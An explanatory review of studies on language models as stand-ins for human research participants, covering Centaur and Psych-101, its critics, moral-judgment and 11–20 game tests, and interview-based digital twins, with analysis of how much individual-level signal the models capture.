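A survey usually records one answer to each question. In many laboratory tasks, participants make dozens or hundreds of similar choices and often learn the outcome of each, so the data also show how people react to recent outcomes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-70B on more than 10 million such choices. The resulting model, Centaur, is the best-known attempt to train a language model on human behavior.

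### One participant's session

The training data, called Psych-101, are written transcripts from 160 experiments with 60,092 participants. (Psych-201 is its larger successor.) In one experiment, people learn a rule that sorts geometric objects into two categories, R and C. After the instructions, the transcript gives the object, the key pressed and the correct category for every trial. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, print an excerpt that stops just before the participant's fourth response:

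| Trial | Object | Key pressed | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small white triangle | R | R |
| 2 | Big white square | R | R |
| 3 | Big black square | C | R |
| 4 | Big black triangle | ? | |

On trial 4, the model must assign a probability to each key. The participant wrongly put a black object in category C and now sees another black object. Some people would drop the idea that black means C after one mistake, and others would try it again. The model therefore needs to predict what people do after an error, which may differ from the correct answer.

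Only the participants' responses carry a penalty, so training does not reward the model for predicting the instructions or the next object. The researchers also left Llama's own weights unchanged. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, they added a second term:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are long, narrow matrices, and α scales their effect. Their width, called the rank, limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. Centaur uses a rank of 8. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. Over the whole model, the additions amount to 0.15% of Llama's size.

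The transcripts rarely describe the participant. Without a description, Centaur can distinguish participants only by their earlier choices. In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) list age, personality and socioeconomic status among the details they hope to add.

### Centaur against models built for one task

Psychologists have mathematical models of many of these tasks. A typical one assumes that people raise their estimate of an option each time it gives a reward, and a single number, the learning rate, sets how fast the estimate rises. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 such models and with Llama before fine-tuning. They trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%, as well as on three experiments from outside the training data. The table shows the average penalty, −log p, for each response.

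| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new participants, Centaur's penalty was equivalent to giving each choice they made a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the task-specific models. Centaur outperformed those models in all but one experiment.

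However, the comparison favored Centaur because Binz and colleagues fitted each task-specific model with a single set of parameter values for all participants, so everyone had the same learning rate. Centaur receives the participant's earlier choices as input and can adjust to a fast or slow learner. A fairer test would also let the task-specific models adjust to each person as the session goes on.

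The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in an otherwise familiar task. Centaur's lead is much larger in the task with three options, but the task-specific model was a weak comparison there because its parameters came from the most similar experiment in the training data, which had two options. Its penalty was 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among three options. Untuned Llama is a better comparison, and Centaur clearly beat it too.

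Fine-tuning also helped in the logical reasoning experiment, which used questions based on the US law school admission test, even though Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning. But with a penalty of 1.65, the fine-tuned model is hard to call accurate. If every response was a choice among five options, as on the real test, guessing evenly would have scored slightly better, at 1.61.

In all these tests, the model receives a record of what a real person did up to that point. A simulated participant in a new study has no such record, so the model has to continue from its own earlier responses. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur this way, including on a task where people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The average score was 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, with almost the same standard deviation (2.9). The researchers counted the averages as equivalent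 because they differed by less than three points, a generous margin given that it is about a full standard deviation.

Another task separates people who repeat whatever was rewarded from those who use the task's structure to plan ahead. Centaur's simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two, as the real participants did. This is good evidence that loss of spread is not inevitable, since fine-tuning on individual choices produced a range of strategies. But both tasks were in Psych-101, so neither result shows that Centaur could simulate people in an unfamiliar experiment.

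### When one word changes the meaning

Schröder and colleagues tested Centaur on moral judgments, which were not part of its training. They slightly reworded each of 30 scenarios from earlier research to change its meaning. Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him became cutting it off to "shave" him, and traps for stray cats became traps for rats. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

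The average human rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while the rating by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.4). GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns 3.8 or higher.

The table shows how the ratings correlated across all 30 scenarios and how far changing a scenario's wording moved its average rating.

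| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Correlation between ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The correlations of 0.99 are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the original scenarios were plainly good or plainly bad. A model could score almost as high just by labeling each one good or bad. The reworded scenarios were less clear-cut, which would lower the correlation for any model that made small errors.

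It is better to compare a model's score on the reworded scenarios with the score it would get if its ratings had stayed the same. Centaur's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.56 with people's ratings of the reworded ones. Its ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.61, so the new text improved its predictions very little. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.53.

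Centaur also scored about the same as the Llama model it came from, despite being fine-tuned on 10 million choices. This is probably because practice at predicting key presses in learning tasks does not teach a model how people judge prisoners or beards. All four models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might well notice the changed words. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what Centaur's fine-tuning failed to add than of the limits of language models.

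### Does the model use the task or only the habits?

A transcript offers an easy way to predict people without using the task at all. Suppose a participant repeats the previous key press 80% of the time. A model that always gives the last key a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for an even guess between two keys. It would look like a fairly good model of human choice while containing nothing about objects, rewards or rules.

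Two critical papers raised this possibility in 2025. In *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu cut the prompt down to the participant's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions, among other changes. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of the results, Centaur kept most of its accuracy. Each paper covered only four experiments.

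Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on models of their own. They trained 14 base models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, with much the same method as Centaur's. They then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments step by step and measured how much of the prediction survived in eight of the models. If an experiment has k possible responses, an even guess has a penalty of ln k. The share of information that a model retains is

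R = (ln k − penalty with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − penalty with the full prompt).

R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. For example, if removing something raises the penalty from 0.44 to 0.50 in a task with two keys, R is 0.19/0.25, or about 0.76.

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Objects and outcomes replaced by placeholders such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
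| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet calculated that masking the objects and outcomes removed 75.7% of the learned information, measured as that step's share of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26. Deleting the instructions accounted for 12.5%, and deleting the sentences around each choice accounted for the rest. A model that relied only on people's habits would have lost nothing when the objects were masked, so the result is strong evidence that the model did not rely on habits alone. Oh and Gobet did find that earlier choices were enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

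The 75.7% probably overstates how much of the predictable behavior depends on the objects and outcomes. A model that lost information but adjusted its confidence would fall no lower than zero. Negative scores mean that the models made confident but wrong predictions, perhaps because they had never seen transcripts full of placeholders. To find out how well habits alone predict people's behavior, researchers would have to train a new model on only the choices and compare its penalty with the full model's.

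Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In the first, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the second, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in this experiment. The models had learned when order matters, which a fixed rule of copying recent choices could not explain.

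The small effect of removing instructions is worrying for simulated participants. After 50 trials, a transcript makes the rules fairly obvious, so a model can do without the instructions. In a new study, the model has no transcript yet, and the instructions may be what the researcher wants to vary. Schröder's rewordings put Centaur in this kind of situation, where it had to rely on a few words, with no earlier choices by the participant to help. Its ratings changed, but by little more than half as much as people's, and often for different scenarios.

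### Transfer to new experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the paper that introduced Psych-201, also tested Centaur on experiments absent from its training data. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did (d = 0.28). This gain is small, but it is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning (0.11).

Centaur did less well on SimBench, where a model has to predict how a group splits on a question without seeing anyone's earlier answers. It scored 8.54, compared with 1.2 for its base model and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Centaur may trail the instruction-tuned model partly because SimBench lets assistants write their predictions as percentages. The result also fits Centaur's training, which taught it to continue one person's session rather than predict a group's answers without one.

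Oh and Gobet's 14 models show the difference between familiar and new experiments more clearly because they were all trained on the same data. On held-out participants in 38 familiar tasks, the eight models in the main comparison had penalties between 0.509 and 0.537. The researchers' reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524 on the same tasks. With a higher rank, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, matched it. On 18 new experiments from Psych-201, the same eight models had penalties between 0.788 and 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide.

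The comparison with untuned models supports the same conclusion. The best untuned model, Qwen3-14B, had a penalty of 0.647 on the familiar tasks, and all 14 fine-tuned models did better. On the new experiments its penalty was 0.869, and only three of the 14 did better. The smallest models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because Qwen3-14B is up to 100 times their size. Still, someone planning a new kind of study might do better with a large untuned model than with a small one fine-tuned on human data.

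After fine-tuning, the size of the original model matters much more for new experiments than for familiar ones. Before fine-tuning, making a Qwen3 model ten times larger lowered its penalty by 0.062 on familiar tasks and 0.118 on new ones. After fine-tuning, the reduction was only 0.014 on familiar tasks but still 0.104 on new ones. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 can apparently make up for a smaller model's size on these 160 experiments, but not on other human behavior. Binz and colleagues noticed the same pattern in a smaller version of Centaur trained on Llama-3.1-8B, which worked well on tasks close to its training data but less reliably on tasks further from it.

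More data of the same kind would not help much. Oh and Gobet trained on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times. With each doubling, the penalty of their largest model fell by less: 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so these figures measure only the benefit of adding people. Since the models already do about as well as they can on familiar tasks, a wider range of experiments is more promising, but these results don't show how many would be enough.

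### The 11–20 game

The 11–20 money request game is a good test of transfer because it is simple and consists of one choice. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The number a player picks roughly shows how many steps ahead they think.

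In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They compared the results with the choices of 108 people in the original study, who typically asked for 17. Most of the models consistently asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its answers varied more than people's. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one.

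Earlier studies had found that language models' choices in the beauty contest, a game similar to the 11–20 game, reflect at least as many steps of reasoning as people's choices do. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized the beauty contest. When asked to reproduce each game's instructions, the models succeeded 75 to 100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game. A good result on a famous experiment may therefore be weak evidence that a model will do well on an obscure one.

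The researchers then tried several remedies:

- Adding the demographic details of 143 real participants to the prompt did not make the answers more varied or more human.
- When they gave the models three example answers, the models mostly copied them.
- Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original paper, with its human results, brought their answers closer to people's, but the difference remained significant.
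- Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices of the 108 people, along with reasons that the researchers reconstructed from the paper, produced a distribution that they could no longer distinguish statistically from the human one.

The fine-tuning result shows again that training on individual answers can restore their spread. It doesn't show that the model can predict new choices, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same 108 choices. A table of how often people chose each number would have done as well. *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (Lee, 2026), a presentation by one of Gao's co-authors, reports that the fine-tuned model failed on a simple variation of the game. This is not surprising, because the training data contained only one version of the rules.

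Centaur, which was trained on 160 experiments, had a better chance. Its answers varied but still did not match people's. The task was an economic game, a type of task that Binz and colleagues planned to add to their data later, so it was new to Centaur. The published Centaur paper does report success on other economic games outside the training data, but it used a different test. Binz and colleagues measured how well Centaur predicted people's responses, while Gao and colleagues tested whether its own answers to a single question had the same distribution as people's. A model can predict responses better than its base model does and still fail to reproduce their distribution.

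Gao and colleagues tested only models from 2023 and 2024, so their results cannot show how today's models would play. They also point out that their paper makes the game a poor test for future models, because a model trained on the paper could have memorized the human results.

### Prediction without explanation

Many cognitive scientists object less to Centaur's predictions than to the idea that it is a step toward a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a path to a model of behavior "sans cognition". Established theories describe mental mechanisms that rule out some behavior. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur doesn't specify any mechanisms, so in their view it could fit data showing such impossible behavior as well as it fits real human data.

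*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also argues that Centaur is less general than it seems. A person who takes part in 160 experiments does a different task in each, but Centaur only ever reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring a humanlike process from humanlike output the "ascription fallacy". It argues that this mistake is especially tempting with Centaur because its training directly rewards humanlike output.

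However, a stand-in for research participants does not need to explain their behavior. A researcher who wants to know whether a task is too hard, or which of two designs will show a larger effect, needs to know only what people will do. *Zenons Demon* accepts that a model can lack generality in the paper's sense and still predict people well. Oh and Gobet also say that their models are not theories of cognition, and recommend using them to estimate the noise ceiling, so that psychologists can see how much predictable behavior a theory has yet to explain. A model's accuracy gives only a lower bound on that ceiling, since a better model might predict more.

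Binz and colleagues give an example of this use in the earlier version of their paper. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated, with some experts more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not, and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. This final rule has only two adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted separately to each participant, and anyone can read it as a description of how people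 choose.

The critics also raise a point that matters even to someone who wants only predictions. Da Pelo and colleagues described the planning task from Centaur's simulations to language models that had not been trained on human choices. Some of these models fitted human behavior about as well as Centaur, and the differences were not always significant. If this holds for other tasks, a good description in the prompt could replace some of the fine-tuning.

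Orr and colleagues point out that people and Centaur did not take the same test. Many participants saw pictures and had to respond within a time limit, while Centaur received a description in words. In the go/no-go task, for instance, the hard part for people is holding back a key press in time, and a written transcript has no time pressure. Giving people the written version would show how much of their behavior depends on the pictures and the time limit, but Binz and colleagues had not done this at the time of the critique.

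## Predicting particular people rather than averages

Centaur can adjust to a participant because its prompt contains that person's earlier choices in the same task. A digital twin has the harder job of predicting a person's answers on one subject from what they have said about other subjects. The most encouraging evidence that this works comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the first version of the study, simulations built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic details reached about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

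### From an interview to a prediction

In the summer of 2024, an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It worked through a fixed list of requests, such as "Tell me the story of your life", and asked its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

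OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted each survey answer from the interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and from notes it had written earlier on the transcript in the role of a psychologist, behavioral economist, political scientist or demographer. It was prompted to describe the kind of person who would choose each option, consider why this participant might choose it, and then make a prediction. The transcript sometimes contained the answer, but otherwise the model had to infer it, for example that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

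In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and compared them with simple guesses. The table gives the share of 150 survey questions on which each prediction matched the participant's answer. The last column divides that share by the participants' own consistency.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
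| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude, demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude, interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

### What a score of 85% can hide

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% relative to the retest, without using any information about the individual. With the revised figures, the interview closes half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency (10.1 of 20.2 percentage points). This is a real gain, but "87%" makes it look much larger. Demographic details close only about 5% of the gap.

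The same problem affects Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and his co-authors built from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. They reported that their digital twins were 88% as accurate as a retest. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation and got 89.0% for the twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini. When they instead predicted each answer with the average answer of the other participants, they got 92.6%.

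Correlations can mislead in a similar way if researchers calculate them across one person's answers. On the personality questionnaire, Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the simulated ones. When Claude was given only demographics, the correlation averaged 0.73. But its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as the error from predicting the average score on each trait for everyone. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulation that gives everyone this pattern will correlate well with most people without distinguishing between them.

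The alternative is to take one question at a time and correlate the real and simulated answers across people. A prediction that is the same for everyone then gets no credit. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 acted as each participant's twin, answering the same questions with that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

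| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Adding hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and economic preferences to the 14 demographic ones did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might give both a 3, while full twins might give them 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point in both cases, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

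Still, 0.197 is a weak correlation. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person (an average gap of 0.175) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

### One answer in four parts

A weak correlation might only mean that people answer inconsistently. Ahn and colleagues tested this by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific signal + noise.

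The general tendency is how much higher or lower than average a person answers across all questions. The question-specific signal is the person's stable deviation from the average on a particular question, after subtracting that general tendency. (They call these the "person signal" and the "person-by-item signal".) Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

Suppose that Maria rates a policy at 65 out of 100 in May and 80 in June, while the average rating stays at 50. Her two answers might break down like this:

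| Part | May | June | Share of variance in deviations, Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 50 | 50 | – |
| General tendency | +6 | +6 | 6.4% |
| Question-specific signal | +19 | +19 | 54.8% |
| Noise | −10 | +5 | 38.8% |
| Answer | 65 | 80 | |

The invented numbers are realistic in size. In Twin-2K-500, the standard deviation is about 7 points for the general tendency, 19 for the question-specific signal and 16 for the noise.

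Nobody can split a single answer this way, but repeated answers from many people make it possible to estimate the shares. Write a person's two deviations from the item mean as d₁ = s + n₁ and d₂ = s + n₂, where s is the stable part and n₁ and n₂ are the noise. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other and to s, the two deviations have only s in common. Their correlation is then

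Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(n)).

Over 49 repeated questions, the deviations in people's first and second answers correlated at 0.612, so noise limits even a perfect predictor of the stable part to 61.2% of the variance in deviations. Such a predictor would correlate with people's answers at √0.612, or about 0.78, compared with 0.197 for the twins in the mega-study. Some people may have remembered their first answers, which would make the noise estimate too low, but the noise would have to be far larger than estimated to explain the twins' results.

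Ahn and colleagues scored each model by subtracting each item's average human answer from both the real and the predicted answers, then squaring the correlation between the two sets of deviations. This gives the share of the variance in people's deviations that the model's predictions explain. They applied this to four datasets, including the held-out studies that Kolluri and colleagues used to test Socrates. They also compared each model's accuracy with that of simply predicting the item's average, estimated from other participants.

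| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, held-out studies | Socrates, trained on pairs of answers | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean is more accurate than the model in all four cases. A researcher with a new question doesn't know the item mean, so it isn't a real alternative to the model. But the comparison shows that accuracy scores in the seventies are not evidence that a model can tell individuals apart, because the item mean scores higher while predicting the same answer for everyone.

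The models' predictions contain some information about individuals, however. When the researchers swapped the mega-study's predictions between participants 10,000 times, the variance explained never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing. The models predict less accurately than the item mean partly because their estimates of the averages are off. Someone who knew the true item mean could predict better by adjusting it slightly in the direction of the twin's deviation.

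The models mostly miss the question-specific signal. In Twin-2K-500, the predictions recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that signal, even though the earlier answer was also noisy.

### Longer personas and newer models

In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. So 14 demographic answers provided about half the benefit, and several hundred more provided the rest. With a shorter summary of each person's psychological test results, the model explained 2.50%.

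Changing the model made less difference. With full personas and default temperatures, GPT-5 explained 2.19%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, GPT-4.1 3.05%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14% and DeepSeek 3.44%. GPT-4.1's higher figure of 4.44% came from a non-default temperature. With a summary persona, Centaur explained 0.20%, almost the same as an ordinary Llama model (0.18%). Its training on laboratory choices apparently did not help it use a persona in surveys.

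All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 has since been 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate on the survey than GPT-4o was in Park's study, with the same people and questions. But it gained about as much when given only demographics as when given interviews and surveys, so it was not much better at using the extra information about each person.

Some differences in accuracy between groups also reflect inconsistency in people's own answers rather than errors by the model. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In Park's data, the gap in accuracy between education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographic personas and 2.7 with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency differed by 3.5 points between the same groups. The simulations were least accurate for people with the least education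 and the lowest incomes, who also changed their own answers most.

### When fine-tuning restores the spread for the wrong people

Both groups that built twins from Twin-2K-500 also fine-tuned models. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers and tested it on the mega-study's new questions. Toubia and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini lightly on 500 personas. Ahn and colleagues compared each tuned model with its untuned version at all three levels of fidelity.

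| Measure | Mega-study, before | After | Twin-2K-500, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, as a share of the human spread | 63% | 93% | 58% | 72% |
| Question-specific signal recovered, in points | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, out of 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

Points are percentage points of the variance in deviations, so the stable question-specific signal in Twin-2K-500 accounts for 54.8 points. In the mega-study, fine-tuning made the simulated answers vary almost as much as real ones, but it also removed more than half of the little information about individuals in the model's answers. The differences between simulated answers were therefore less related to the people they represented.

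When a persona doesn't fully determine people's answers, a model can't both predict each person as well as possible and match the full spread of human answers. Suppose a persona explains a share ρ of the variance in people's deviations. If the model gives its best single guess for each person, the guesses explain that share, but their spread (standard deviation) is only √ρ times the human spread. If the model instead draws each answer at random from the correct distribution for people with that persona, the draws have the full human spread, but their correlation with the real answers is ρ, so they explain only ρ² of the variance. When ρ is 10%, the best guesses explain 10% of the variance with about a third of the human spread, while the random draws explain 1% with the full spread.

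Guesses about particular people should therefore vary less than the people themselves do, and this kind of narrowness is not a defect. But treating the same guesses as a sample of the population would be a mistake.

Random draws cannot explain the mega-study result, though, because the main comparison used a temperature of 0 before and after fine-tuning. The training may have gone badly, since the tuned model's item means were off by an average of 20 points and Peng's group reported that it followed instructions less well. But badly misjudged averages are at most part of the reason for the result. At a temperature of 0.7, the tuned model's error was only 10.2 points, or 9.5 when it also had to answer in a fixed format, not far above the untuned model's 8 to 9. Even with the fixed format, it explained only 1.85% of the variance in deviations, compared with 3.05% for the untuned model at the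 same temperature.

The Socrates models were fine-tuned on human answers from 170 studies. The version trained on single answers explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in those studies, but 0.73% in the 40 held-out studies, less than an untuned GPT-4o-mini (1.77%). The version trained on pairs of answers explained 3.65% and 1.83%, respectively. Kolluri and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning improves the predicted distribution of answers in new studies, but the ability to predict who gives which answer did not carry over in the same way.

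### Is the model weak, or is the information missing?

A persona can only help with questions related to what it contains. On ten repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 about participants' own support for various policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points of question-specific signal. On another 29 questions, mostly from experiments with randomly assigned conditions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. People's answers to both sets were stable, so both had plenty of signal to recover. Either the personas contained little that was relevant to the 29 questions, or the model failed to connect the relevant information to them.

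Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression to estimate a lower limit on how much predictive information the records contain. Ridge regression predicts an answer from a weighted sum of other answers and penalizes large weights. They fitted one regression per question and tested it on participants who were not in the training data. The regressions explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models.

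So the records do contain more information about individuals than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini extracted. But the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. With more than a thousand such answers, it can detect that, say, impatient people rate some obscure item higher. A language model has to infer such a pattern from general knowledge. The result therefore does not show that a better language model could reach 15% on a question nobody has answered yet.

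Ridge regression finds only simple additive patterns, so a different method could extract more than 15% from the records. But even with its advantage, ridge regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. The information needed to explain much of the rest is probably missing from the records, although the regression alone is not proof of this.

Park's revised study separates the two causes better because the researchers changed the information and the training independently. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' survey answers and tested it on other participants' answers to the same questions.

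| Model | Demographics | Interview and other survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | – | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 75.2% |

Fine-tuning added 6.2 percentage points to Qwen's accuracy when the information stayed the same, while richer information added 13.0 when the training stayed the same. Training on hundreds of other people's answers did little for a model given only demographics, which suggests that the main obstacle there was a lack of information. But once the model had the interviews and surveys, better training clearly helped it use them. Here fine-tuning improved spread as well as individual accuracy, with the tuned model's answers reaching 90% of the human spread.

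This result may differ from the losses in Ahn's comparisons because of what was new in each test. Park's model was tested on new people but familiar questions, while Peng's tuned model and Socrates were tested on new questions. Training on a question teaches a model which facts about a person matter for that question, but so far there is little evidence that models transfer this knowledge to questions of a different kind.

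Other people's answers help predict a person's answers even without a language model. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers. When trained on 25 other participants, the trees were right 57.6% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer. With 200 participants they reached 69.8%, about the same as Claude with an interview, and with 841 they reached 72.6%. Claude matched the 72.6% without seeing anyone's answers to the target question. Claude was also much better at using free text. A similar classifier given a numerical summary of each interview was right only 61.6% of the time.

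Claude's predictions also pass the test that the older models failed. The researchers asked Claude how likely each of 200 participants was to choose each possible answer, then measured the squared gap between these probabilities and the person's actual choice. They compared this error with that of a forecast that uses the sample's split on the question for everyone. Claude's error was 28% smaller when it was given interviews and surveys, but only 3% smaller when it was given demographics.

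The difference from Ahn's results probably has more to do with the questions than with a stronger model. The General Social Survey has many related questions, including over a dozen on public spending and several on suicide. The researchers removed from the prompt the questions Claude was answering, but closely related ones could remain. The interviews helped for a different reason. The researchers estimate that an interview contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. They removed 27 questions that closely duplicated something in the interview. When Claude had only the interview, its agreement with participants, corrected for chance, was 0.46 on facts and behavior and 0.28 on political attitudes.

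The mega-study's questions, such as how willing someone is to share a particular article, had fewer such connections to the record. Park and colleagues advise against paying for an interview about fashion to predict answers about exercise. Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. The interviews remain private, so other researchers cannot fully check how much the transcripts reveal about the survey answers.

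### Choices in games and laboratory tasks

Richer information did not improve predictions for the economic games in Park's study, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to give a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The fine-tuned Qwen model reached 0.24, but only by giving almost everyone the same answer. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal what people value but not how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake.

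Binz and colleagues ran a much larger test of personas on Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. Before each transcript, they added a short interview with what they knew about the participant, such as age, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. They then measured how much this improved a model's predictions of the person's responses. The effect was practically zero, ranging from d = −0.02 for a small instruction-tuned Llama model to d = 0.02 for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. The result was the same in developmental studies alone, where age is known to affect behavior.

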